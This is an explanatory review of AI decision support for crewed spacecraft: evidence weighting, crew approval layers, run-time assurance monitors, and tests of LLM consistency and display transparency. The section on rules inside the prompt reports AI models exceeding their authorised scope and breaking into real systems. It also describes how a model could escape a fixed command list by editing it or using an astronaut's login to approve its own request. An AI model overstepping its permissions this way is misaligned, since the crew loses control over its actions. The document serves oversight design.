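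Software can calculate such evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a quantity called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $x$, it is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

where $\bar{h}$ means that $h$ is false. The weight is positive if the observation is more likely when the hypothesis is true, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. The tool adds up the weights of all the observations. Le and colleagues also let the person multiply each weight by an importance factor. An astronaut who knows that someone knocked a gauge last week could set its factor to zero.

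Adding the weights is valid only if the observations are independent of each other once we know whether the hypothesis is true. As an invented example, suppose the jump in tank level and the jump in pressure are each five times as likely with a leak as without one. If the odds of a leak start out even, two independent readings raise its probability to 96%. If both readings passed through the same faulty computer, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is only 83%. The system therefore has to use the provenance of each reading in its calculation as well as show it to the crew.

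*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such tools on computational argumentation, which represents claims together with the arguments that support or attack them. This could suit the ammonia alarm, because the failed self-test is mainly a reason to disregard the tank reading, and a plain sum of weights does not naturally express that. It is a position paper and does not test the proposal.

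Two studies have compared the approaches. Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group was more accurate than the other two. It followed fewer wrong predictions than the first group, but made slightly less use of correct ones.

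They relied on the displayed evidence more than on their own background knowledge. That may be sensible for house prices, but it could be a drawback on a spacecraft, where the astronaut may have information that the software lacks.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without AI, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a recommendation but no explanation.

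Accepting a lower standard of evidence for a toxic leak means fewer missed leaks but more needless evacuations, which may be a good trade-off. The problem is that the screen layout lowered the standard without anyone deciding that it should. Both studies tested lay people on tasks with nothing at stake, and Miller, who proposed the approach, was involved in both. The studies give reasonable support for showing several hypotheses, but they do not establish how much trained astronauts would benefit.

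Miller limits the proposal to important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence, and that his approach will probably demand more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes the same point about effort and adds that users may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. In the first minute of the ammonia alarm, the crew needed a clear instruction to leave, but over the next ten hours they could have used a list of competing explanations.

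### The same alarm on the way to Mars

Lopez-Francos and colleagues designed their architecture around this division. In their example, the ammonia alarm recurs on a spacecraft whose crew cannot consult Mission Control in time.

1. Pre-approved software isolates the ventilation. The assistant tells the crew to move to a safe area and to confirm when everyone is clear.
2. The assistant asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or odd noises before leaving. It stores the crew's own words alongside its interpretation of them.
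3. A diagnostic program ranks three hypotheses: a real leak, a false reading, and another fault in the cooling system. Nobody noticed anything, which makes a leak less likely, but the module stays closed because a leak would be so dangerous.
4. A free-flying robot already inside the closed module inspects the heat exchanger with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor. Its orders specify the target, the measurements, the conditions for stopping and a time limit.
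5. The robot finds no ammonia and nothing abnormal, and separate diagnostics show that the data-handling unit is in an inconsistent state. A false reading moves to the top of the ranking. The assistant explains which observations changed the order, and warns that one clean measurement does not make the whole cabin safe.
6. The crew approves a restart of the unit. A conventional program carries it out, and the alarm signal clears.
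7. The module stays closed until an independent measurement of the cabin air comes back clean and the crew confirms the reopening.

The last step is necessary because the restart could clear the alarm even if the ship had a leak. The same unit raised the alarm and reported the all-clear, so the all-clear is not independent evidence that there is no leak.

The robot would have supplied the measurement that controllers lacked in 2015, but so would an air monitor if someone had plugged it in. A robot is worth having when the crew needs to check somewhere that nobody thought to put a sensor.

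Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype of this sequence. Locally run language, speech and vision models handled the conversation and the pictures, and a small desktop robot spoke to the "crew". A mobile robot, standing in for the free flyer, drove itself to a mock equipment rack and sent back real photographs. The spacecraft telemetry was synthetic and the ammonia reading was simulated. In the demonstrated run, the whole sequence worked, and the log recorded every request, check and approval.

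Lopez-Francos and colleagues showed that the parts of their prototype work together. They did not compare people using the system with people working without it, so the run did not show that it improves decisions, and they do not claim that it does. Because they supplied the ammonia reading themselves, the run also could not test whether the system would reach the right diagnosis when the evidence was doubtful. They intend to test missing, late and conflicting evidence next, and suggest studies in CHAPEA, NASA's simulated Mars habitat.

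### "Not measured" and "none found"

The architecture distinguishes between a measurement that was never taken, a measurement that failed, and a working sensor that detected nothing. A carelessly written program might store all three as zero. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this distinction matters.

Suppose a leak and a false alarm are equally likely. The robot's sensor would miss a real leak one time in ten, and when the ship has no leak it reads clean 98% of the time. A clean reading then lowers the chance of a leak to

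$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 9\%$$

If the robot never reached the heat exchanger, the chance is still 50%. A program that recorded the missing reading as "0 ammonia" would show the crew 9% when the risk was more than five times as high.

Even a true report of "none found" needs to state when and where the check was made. According to Harding, a slow leak might not put a measurable amount of ammonia into the cabin for up to a day. Within the first hours, a clean reading is therefore about as likely with a slow leak as with no leak, so its weight of evidence against a slow leak is close to zero. If half of all leaks are slow, the sensor would read clean in 54% of leaks, and a clean reading would lower the chance of a leak only to about 36%. Few commanders would open the hatch at that level of risk. In the architecture, the record for each piece of evidence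 includes its source, time, location and quality, which a program would need to tell these cases apart.

### Who may look and who may act

Lopez-Francos and colleagues separate *epistemic actions*, which gather information, from *operational actions*, which change the vehicle or commit the crew to a serious response. The language model can propose both kinds but cannot authorize them. A separate authority layer checks each request against fixed rules. This resembles run-time assurance, in which a simple program that engineers can verify supervises one that is too complex to verify.

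| Action | Example | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Question the crew, fetch data, send the robot | The authority layer, which also asks the crew where the rules require it |
| Pre-approved safing | Isolate the ventilation | People, before the flight |
| Change the vehicle, crew aboard | Restart the data-handling unit | The crew |
| Change the vehicle, nobody aboard | Isolate a faulty power connection | People, in advance, and only if the action is reversible |
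| Reopen the module | End the isolation | The crew, after an independent measurement |

Mission Control can read the log and give advice when the link allows, but it has no approval role. The crew may accept, modify, decline or postpone what the system proposes. The design does not specify which crew member must agree. A real mission would need a rule for when two astronauts disagree or the commander is asleep.

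The distinction between gathering information and changing the ship fits a concern from the theory of approval, that people who confirm dozens of commands a day stop reading them. In the ammonia example, the software can ask questions and collect data without approval, and the crew approves only the one command that changes the ship.

The 2015 alarm shows that the boundary between gathering information and operating the vehicle can be difficult to draw. At one point controllers restarted the water loop just to check its pressure, but this changed the vehicle's configuration, and the loop grew steadily warmer because the heat exchanger was still out of use. The architecture sensibly counts any action that alters the vehicle's configuration as operational, whatever its purpose. Some information is also too dangerous to collect. The prototype's rules excluded sending a person into the closed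 module, for example, although that was the simplest way to get an air sample.

The design is weaker on safing. It requires automatic actions to be reversible when the ship is empty, but sets no such condition on pre-approved safing with a crew aboard. In 2015 the response to a false reading included venting nitrogen. Designers of a Mars ship could make false alarms less harmful by having the system close the hatch and stop the ventilation automatically, but leaving venting to the crew unless waiting would be worse.

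### Simulating the consequences of a spacewalk

The ammonia prototype mainly looks for the cause of a problem, while RASAGE (Retrieval and Simulation Augmented Guidance Engine) mainly predicts what will happen if the crew carries out a plan. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* presents RASAGE as a stand-in for Mission Control during spacewalks, with several AI agents that each take one of the ground team's roles, such as planning or physiology. RASAGE retrieves approved procedures and flight rules, and runs conventional simulations of the astronaut's body, the surroundings and the equipment.

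In an invented example, an astronaut on Mars has three hours of oxygen and is 80 minutes' walk from the airlock. She wants to spend half an hour at a second site, which would add 20 minutes to the walk. The retrieval step finds a rule that requires an hour's oxygen in reserve, and the simulation calculates that her plan would take 130 minutes and leave 50 minutes of oxygen. The assistant can then show the rule, the arithmetic and the ten-minute shortfall, along with an alternative that satisfies the rule, such as a 20-minute stop. The crew can check each part separately, which would be difficult if a language model had output only "not advised".

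The UC Davis team tested the design by reconstructing the Apollo 14 spacewalks, and reports that the agents could replicate key functions of Mission Control while keeping their answers traceable to source documents. The team also created EVA-Bench, a set of more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalk operations. The AI models did well at retrieving procedures, but considerably worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. A crew far from Earth would most want help with planning and contingencies, because it can look up procedures without AI. The result supports using conventional simulations to calculate consequences, but it doesn't settle who would notice if the language model simulated the wrong plan.

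Mavrakis, Law and Shum argue in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* for taking simulation further with a *digital twin*, a computer model of the actual ship that is kept up to date by sensor readings. A crew could try out a repair on the twin before touching the hardware, which would be particularly valuable if the action were irreversible. But the twin would reproduce any errors in its data. Given the false tank reading of 2015, it might have forecast ammonia spreading through the cabin in convincing detail. The display should therefore show where a prediction's input data came from, as it should for a diagnosis.

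### Medical interfaces

Medical decision support is harder to design because the person using the tool may also be the patient. *Transdisciplinary Design of Trust-Driven Clinical Decision Support Interface for Cyber-Physical Human Teams* describes ExMEDI, a concept that Wojdecka and Platt developed after interviewing 25 specialists in fields such as space medicine, astronaut training and engineering. ExMEDI guides the crew through diagnosing a condition, choosing a treatment and delivering it. For each treatment on board, it shows the success rate, the possible side effects and how much of the ship's supplies the treatment would use.

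Its most original feature is a picture of diagnostic confidence. A dark blue area shows the risk from a condition, given its likelihood and consequences, and a light blue area shows the uncertainty in the diagnosis. A yellow area marks the part of that uncertainty that tests available on board could remove. This helps the crew decide whether to wait and learn more before an irreversible step, but it doesn't fully settle the decision, because a test is worth running only if the result could change the treatment. If the crew would give the same antibiotic either way, they have no reason to use up a test kit, even if the yellow area is large.

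ExMEDI also estimates its user's state. If an astronaut seems distressed, short of oxygen or pressed for time, the interface offers fewer options or gives direct instructions, though the astronaut can switch the detail back on. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* similarly extends the SAT model to transparency in both directions between human and machine. Simplifying the screen helps a confused person, who cannot weigh three hypotheses, but it also brings back the single recommendation for the user least able to question it. One remedy is to show the full evidence to somebody else. In one ExMEDI scenario, the detailed display returns when the ship's medical officer joins in.

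In *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight*, Wojdecka, Balint and Platt (2025) had specialists act out such scenarios, some playing astronauts and one playing the software. In one, a sleep-deprived astronaut hides the problem for fear of losing privacy, becomes confused and refuses to talk to the assistant, which alerts the medical officer. Based on these sessions, the team recommends separate private and shared screens. It also recommends that after the assistant makes a mistake, it show what went wrong, such as a conflict between two data sources. The role-play sometimes replaced real diagnoses with "Condition A and B" to keep attention on trust, so it could help find design problems but could not measure medical accuracy or whether anyone's trust matched the tool's reliability.

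In another scenario, an astronaut feels a sharp pain in the hip while walking on Mars, and the software gives a pain reliever before the medical officer has examined anyone. Nobody can take back a dose once it is given. Under the ammonia architecture's rules, giving the drug would be an operational action and would need the crew's approval unless people had cleared it in advance. Wojdecka and colleagues propose that crews agree before the mission on when the assistant should involve other people. That agreement could also list the drugs the assistant may give without asking and the maximum dose of each.

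## Software tests: keeping an assistant predictable and within its limits

A crew can agree before launch which drugs an assistant may give without asking, but the agreement protects them only if the software follows it every time. Engineers can check this on the ground by running the software hundreds or thousands of times. These tests measure how the program behaves, not how a crew would respond to it. The published tests of spacecraft assistants have so far been small.

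### Four parts of predictable behaviour

"Predictable" covers at least four properties, and an assistant can have some without the others.

| Property | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same advice | Run one case many times | Identical readings produce "replace the valve" once and "restart the pump" the next time |
| Small changes in the input do not flip the advice | Reword the question, reorder the options, or shift a reading within the sensor's margin of error | The diagnosis changes because the astronaut typed "cold loop" instead of "loop is cold" |
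| The tool indicates when a case is outside its competence | Include faults it has no data on, and compare its confidence when right and when wrong | It reports 90% confidence about equipment it has no data on |
| The tool stays within its permissions | Set tasks that are easier to finish by breaking a rule | It reopens a closed module to get a measurement |

The second property needs care because some small changes should change the advice. On Soyuz MS-10, for example, the threshold for an abort was a tilt of seven degrees, so a slight difference near that angle determined whether to abort. Testers have to decide in advance which differences should affect the advice.

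Software with all four properties can still cause an automation surprise, because a surprise depends on what the operator expected as well as what the program did. The engine shutdown in the 1968 lunar module test was such a surprise, even though the software followed its rule exactly and would have done so again with the same readings.

Surprises are especially likely when software behaves differently in different modes. Suppose an assistant may restart a pump by itself in an empty module but needs consent when someone is inside. An astronaut who enters during a restart sees it stop for no visible reason. The rule is sensible, but the astronaut will mistake the stop for a fault unless the screen shows which rule applies. Engineers need people as well as software to test for this. They can pause a simulation, ask the operator what the program will do next, and compare the answer with what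 it does.

### The same question, asked three times

The first property is the easiest to measure. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten faults: Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-A22B. The missions in the test were all uncrewed and included surveillance satellites, underwater vehicles that clear mines, and buoys on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan.

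Each prompt gave the communication delay, the time in which the event would unfold, a numerical description of the fault, and a fixed list of options. The model had to return its choice, its confidence, its reasoning, and whether acting without ground control was justified. The researchers tested every model on every fault three times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 180 answers.

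Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's answer. A language model writes its answer in small pieces. For each piece it gives every candidate a score, then draws one at random, with high scores more likely to win. At temperature $T$, the probability of a candidate with score $z_i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the only candidates are "restart" and "wait", and "restart" scores 0.6 higher. The model picks "wait" 35% of the time at $T = 1$, 12% at $T = 0.30$, and about six times in a million at $T = 0.05$. If the scores differ by only 0.03, it picks "wait" 35% of the time even at $T = 0.05$. A low temperature therefore makes answers repeatable unless two options are nearly tied.

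De Curtò and colleagues measured stability as the share of each set of three answers that matched the majority. It averaged 0.989 at a temperature of 0.05, where one of 90 answers differed from the majority, and 0.956 at 0.30, where four of 90 did. Stability fell most in cases with short communication delays, such as a navigation failure in the mine-clearing vehicles, where the researchers consider the choice ambiguous. This fits the idea that answers vary more when options are nearly tied, but a difference of three answers is too small to establish a pattern.

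The models were consistent much more often than they were right. At the lower temperature, by majority vote, Llama chose correctly in eight cases out of ten, Qwen in six and DeepSeek in five. In one case, a clock was drifting in a swarm of small satellites. Llama and Qwen both chose to correct it immediately, with 92% confidence. The correct choice in the answer key was to tolerate the drift, because the correction would take eight minutes and do the science more harm than good. In another case, a Titan buoy had 10% less power than it needed, and DeepSeek consistently chose to continue all of the buoy's scientific work.

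Lowering the temperature cannot correct such errors because it leaves the model's scores unchanged. A model that scores the wrong option highest will choose it more reliably. Majority voting, which the researchers recommend, has the same weakness. With three independent answers, the majority is right 90% of the time if each answer has an 80% chance of being right, but only 3% of the time if each has a 10% chance. Voting between different models helps if they make different mistakes, but on the clock fault Llama and Qwen would have outvoted DeepSeek whatever it answered.

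The models' stated confidence would not have helped anyone spot the wrong answers either, since it averaged 0.84 for correct answers and 0.82 for wrong ones. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that it cannot be used to indicate reliability. These models therefore did badly on the third property.

The accuracy figures are less informative than the failures. Ten cases are very few, and the researchers plan at least 30 more carefully checked ones. They also tested a rule that always picks the most cautious option. It scored zero, which makes the models look good by comparison but also means that caution was never the right answer. The test therefore could not penalise a model for being too bold when a crew should stop and wait. Newer models had overtaken all three by late 2026. The average response time of 1.96 seconds came from cloud servers, so it is a poor guide to speed on a spacecraft's slower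 computers.

### A medical examination for software

Developers have tested the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, a medical tool from Google and NASA, on cases closer to a crew's needs. They used an Objective Structured Clinical Examination, a medical school test in which examiners use a checklist to mark how a candidate handles a staged case. In *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision*, Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025) had a volunteer play the crew's medical officer and consult the assistant. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, scored the assistant at 74% for a case of flank pain, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury.

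These percentages are checklist scores, not the share of correct diagnoses. In a version of the test that Nelson and colleagues presented in February 2025, the checklist covered introduction, history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. If these six parts counted equally, an assistant with no marks for treatment and full marks for the rest would score 83%, which is higher than the real assistant scored on ear pain.

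Nelson and colleagues say in their abstract that the tool did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes struggled with complex cases. The weak treatment advice is the more worrying problem, because a dose cannot be undone.

The three physicians' scores correlated strongly, at 0.74 or more for each pair. This does not necessarily mean they gave similar scores, because two examiners' scores can correlate strongly even if one always marks 20 points lower than the other.

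The assistant also changed between tests. In the February version, a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 75%, while a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion scored 78.5%. *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 24-billion-parameter one so that it would run on a rugged portable computer. The paper reports "77-88% accuracy vs. physician" and answers "without hallucinations" (invented facts), but does not give the number of answers checked.

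Nelson and colleagues list "Prompt is EVERYthing" among their lessons. If the score depends that much on the developers' instructions, the assistant may also be sensitive to how a tired astronaut phrases a question, which is the second property in the table. None of these presentations reports a test of sensitivity to phrasing, or of how often the assistant gave the same answer twice.

A score therefore applies only to one combination of model, instructions and hardware. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of general-purpose AI models for robots in space, recommends regression tests before releasing an updated component. These repeat the old tests to check whether the update has broken something that used to work. On a Mars mission, ground teams would have to run them before sending the crew a new version, and the crew should be able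 to go back to the old one.

The assistant was still under evaluation in 2026. In May of that year, Truong Le described it in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration* as a proof of concept that now worked with a hand-held ultrasound device, which the team had shown in a simulated mission. According to Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, one of its programs can guide an untrained person through scanning the kidneys or bladder.

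An earlier version of the assistant depended on a cloud connection, which a distant spacecraft would not have. The software company Red Hat says researchers now run the assistant offline on a ground copy of a computer aboard the ISS and will demonstrate it to NASA's leadership after validating it. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) confirmed in June that the assistant was in testing and not in operational use. Neither source reports new medical scores.

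In October, Dille's (2026) *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* reported on a proof-of-concept robot for medical and routine tasks. According to TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep*, the robot builds on the assistant and would fetch and position equipment, while people kept control of diagnosis and treatment. In its first laboratory trials, it found and moved a medical bag 85% of the time. A failure to move a bag is easier to notice than a wrong dose in a fluent answer.

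### Rules inside the prompt and outside the model

A developer can try to keep an assistant within its permissions by writing them into its instructions, for example "never reopen a closed module without the crew's approval". This makes a violation less likely, but the model generates commands the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process rules out a forbidden command.

Current AI models sometimes exceed their limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests.

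Testing alone can't give enough assurance either. If a model commits no violations in $n$ independent trials, its true violation rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be one in 1,000. An assistant that handles 40 requests a day for two and a half years answers about 36,500 of them, so around 36 violations would be compatible with a perfect test record. Real requests will also include situations that the testers did not think of.

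A separate program can enforce the same permissions much more reliably. The model can only submit a request from a fixed list of commands. The separate program looks up the request in a table, checks the ship's state and the record of approvals, and either forwards the command or blocks it. With 50 commands, four ship states and three levels of approval, the table has only 600 combinations, and engineers can test every one. The ammonia prototype similarly leaves crew-approved commands to a conventional program, and the inhibits in NASA's human-rating rules protect against slips on the same principle.

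Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed list limits which commands a model can send, but the program that carries out those commands determines their physical effects. "Restart pump" might be harmless one day and flood a pipe on another, so engineers have to check that program too. The model must also have no other route to the equipment, because the list offers little protection if the model can edit it or use an astronaut's login to approve its own request.

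### Checking each command before it acts

A table that allows or blocks commands works for a valve or a hatch, but less well for steering, because the safe amount of thrust changes from moment to moment. *Run-time assurance* covers such cases with a monitor that checks each command as the system runs and replaces any that would break a limit.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe a version from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It is for uncrewed satellites that fly around another satellite to inspect it. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, controls the movements. The team and researchers at Stanford proved that one such network would always dock and never crash, but only for a simple two-dimensional docking problem. More complex networks are beyond the reach of such proofs, so the programme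 puts a simpler program that engineers can verify between the network and the spacecraft. In each cycle:

1. The network reads the satellite's state, such as its position and speed, and outputs the command it would like to send.
2. The monitor works out whether that command would keep the satellite within its limits.
3. If so, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor substitutes a safe command.
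5. The spacecraft carries out whichever command the monitor sent.
6. The operator's display shows what the network wanted and what the satellite actually did.

The monitor can find a substitute command in two ways. A *switching* monitor predicts where the network's command would lead and, if the path leaves the safe region, hands control to a backup program that engineers have already verified. An *optimising* monitor looks for the allowed command closest to the network's, which disturbs the mission less.

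An optimising monitor has to step in before the satellite reaches a limit, since a moving satellite can't stop instantly. Let $h$ be the remaining safety margin, so that $h \ge 0$ means safe. One common rule lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h$$

As a simplified example, suppose the satellite must stay at least 10 metres from its target, the network commands the closing speed directly, and $a$ is 0.02 per second. At 110 metres the margin is 100 metres, so the monitor allows up to 2 metres per second. At 60 metres it allows up to 1 metre per second, so if the network commands 1.5, the monitor reduces it to 1. At 10 metres it allows no further approach.

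The real system handles many limits together. Hobbs and colleagues say there are 14 and list 11, including keeping the battery charged, keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun, and staying on a path that would not cause a collision if the thrusters failed. Under this arrangement, called management by exception, the operator can change the limits' values, rank the limits, switch some off, or override the network with commands written in advance.

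The team tested the combination in simulation and on small drones that flew as if they were satellites. It stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances. On commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the network and most versions of the monitor each needed well under two milliseconds per cycle, easily fast enough for ten commands a second. These tests support the engineering, but the team has yet to study whether experienced operators understand the interface or trust the system to the right degree.

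Networks that trained with the monitor in place came to depend on it to handle risky situations, unless the training penalised them each time it intervened. A poor controller can therefore have a low rate of broken limits, so engineers should also count how often the monitor intervenes.

The monitor works the same way whether a person or software sends the command. In one laboratory test, people steered a sensor with a joystick, and the monitor kept it from pointing into a forbidden zone. On a crewed ship, the same software could overrule an astronaut, which would conflict with NASA's override requirement. Designers would have to decide which limits also apply to the crew, and give the crew a way to deliberately override the others.

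### What a monitor cannot catch

Run-time assurance's guarantee holds as long as the limits are right, the measurements are accurate, the ship moves as the software predicts, and at least one allowed command exists.

If engineers set a 10-metre minimum distance but forget a solar panel that sticks out 12 metres, the monitor will steer the satellite into the panel while reporting that it is within limits. On Mir, with the radar off, a monitor would have had no distance or speed to check. Limits can also conflict, for instance if a satellite has to face the Sun to charge its battery but doing so would blind a sensor. The limit that the operator ranked lower then gives way. A satellite could also stay within every limit but never finish its job, for instance by circling its target forever on a safe path without inspecting it. On a crewed ship with a failing fuel cell, staying within limits without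 dealing with the failure would be fatal.

For an assistant that only advises, the larger gap is that bad advice may break no limit. Suppose a medical assistant mistakes appendicitis for an infection and recommends an antibiotic, and the patient is harmed by going days without the right treatment. A monitor that blocks overdoses and drugs to which the patient is allergic would not catch this mistake, because the dose is normal and the patient has no allergy. The astronaut also gives the drug by hand, so no command passes through the monitor.

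In the earlier approval model, 50 recommendations out of 1,000 were wrong. If ten of those break a written limit, the monitor stops them and the crew has to catch the other 40. Those 40 are probably harder to spot because they look like ordinary good advice. The crew may also check less carefully if they assume the monitor has already checked.

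## Laboratory experiments: does transparency improve decisions?

What the tool shows a crew partly determines whether they catch advice that is wrong but breaks no rule. Psychologists have tested this with simpler tasks than running a spacecraft, such as choosing a drone for a mission, steering a ship or comparing photographs of faces. Their results suggest that a good display helps people accept right advice and often speeds them up, but there is much less evidence that it helps them refuse wrong advice.

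### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, volunteers make the same kind of decision dozens of times with help from an aid. The experimenter knows the right answers, chooses when the aid will be wrong, and varies how much of its reasoning the volunteers see. The computer records each choice and how long it took. Afterwards, the volunteers rate their workload and their trust in the aid.

Experimenters can use these records to estimate two quantities in the approval model, the share of wrong advice that people catch ($c$) and the share of right advice that they wrongly refuse ($v$). They need both because a display can improve one and worsen the other. In a hypothetical example, an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One group sees a plain display, and another sees the same advice with a persuasive explanation.

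| Advice | Response | Plain display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 64 | 76 |
| Right | Refuse (*disuse*) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong | Accept (*misuse*) | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong | Refuse | 12 | 2 |

The persuasive display raises agreement with the aid from 72% to 94% and the number of correct decisions from 76 to 78, but people catch only two of the aid's 20 errors instead of 12. If following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, total harm rises from 56 units to 94.

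Researchers separate a general tendency to agree from the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which they call *sensitivity*. If people accept a share $H$ of right advice and a share $F$ of wrong advice, sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores zero. In the example, sensitivity falls from 1.10 with the plain display to 0.36 with the persuasive one. Appropriate reliance requires high sensitivity, whereas a high rate of agreement may only mean that people have stopped checking.

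Asking people how much they trust the aid is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. In one experiment that *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes, trust ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

### Showing how the aid reached its answer

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 students and other volunteers 120 military missions. Participants had up to 60 seconds per mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, on how much each of these mattered for the mission, and on hazards such as thunderstorms along the route. A program called the Recommender proposed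 one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups, which differed in the Recommender's reliability and the transparency of its display. The Recommender was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. The medium-transparency display showed bar charts of its final scores for each vehicle. The high-transparency display added the hazards it had counted and how much each one had changed the score. The Recommender's mistakes came from overlooking a hazard or miscalculating its effect. With high transparency, participants could find these mistakes by comparing the chart with the map.

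Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so that a lucky guess would not count as understanding. After each mission they learned whether they had been right.

| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice and judged its information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
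| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Refused wrong advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Trust varied with reliability instead, as well-calibrated trust should, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one. With medium transparency, people handled correct advice worse when it came from the less reliable aid, but with high transparency this difference was no longer significant.

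The results for wrong advice were less encouraging. With high transparency, people refused 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid but only 65% from the more reliable one. With medium transparency, they refused 67% from the more reliable aid. People accepted about a third of that aid's wrong recommendations, even when the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at an aid they had found reliable, but the team did not track eye movements, so they can't rule out that people looked but misunderstood.

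The more reliable aid gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and its recommended plan could still be right in some of those. Each participant therefore had few chances to refuse wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The approval model can be used to estimate what these results would mean for a crew. With the earlier values ($q = 0.95$, $W = 100$, $M = 40$) and people catching about 70% of wrong advice with either display, approval prevents an average loss of 3.5 per recommendation. If every mistake on right advice counts as a refusal, wrong refusals cause an average loss of 4.6 with medium transparency and 2.3 with high. Before counting delay, approval is therefore harmful on balance with medium transparency and useful with high. Counting every mistake as a refusal overstates the refusals, because some participants accepted the right plan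 but misjudged its information.

For an irreversible action with $W = 1{,}000$, approval is worthwhile with either display. Accepting wrong advice still causes an average loss of 15 per recommendation, while the better display saves only 2.3, by preventing wrong refusals. This kind of transparency therefore does least to reduce wrong acceptances, which are the most harmful errors when an action cannot be undone.

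### Explaining beforehand, or showing confidence

An explanation can also come before the task, when nobody is in a hurry. Pharmer and colleagues tested this with an online game in which students steered a ship to avoid a collision. An aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. Players had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right and passing behind the other ship. In an earlier study by Wickens and colleagues, players often refused Caskade's advice to turn left, which went against this rule.

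For the new experiment, Pharmer and colleagues changed Caskade to take the rule into account, and told the 72 players beforehand that it considered safety, efficiency and the rule. Players followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% before.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison is between two separate studies. Both the aid and the instructions had changed, so the explanation may not have caused the difference. Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier figure for left turns as 63% in their introduction. If that is the comparable number, compliance did not rise. They report better performance in their abstract, but say in the general discussion that the distance between the ships had not improved. Explaining the aid beforehand plausibly helped, but they did not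 show that it made the players safer.

The second experiment was a properly randomised test of a different form of transparency, confidence ratings. All 56 players received the explanation beforehand, and half also saw how confident Caskade was in each recommendation. The ratings made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Players who saw them followed 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 51% for those who didn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

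The confidence ratings may be part of the reason. Caskade was right on all the easy problems but showed only 75% to 80% confidence. On the hardest, it was right on seven of 12 but showed 65% to 69%. The ratings therefore made easy and hard problems look more alike than they were. Players also seemed able to recognise hard problems without help, since the two groups together followed 81% of the advice on the easiest problems and 64% on the hardest.

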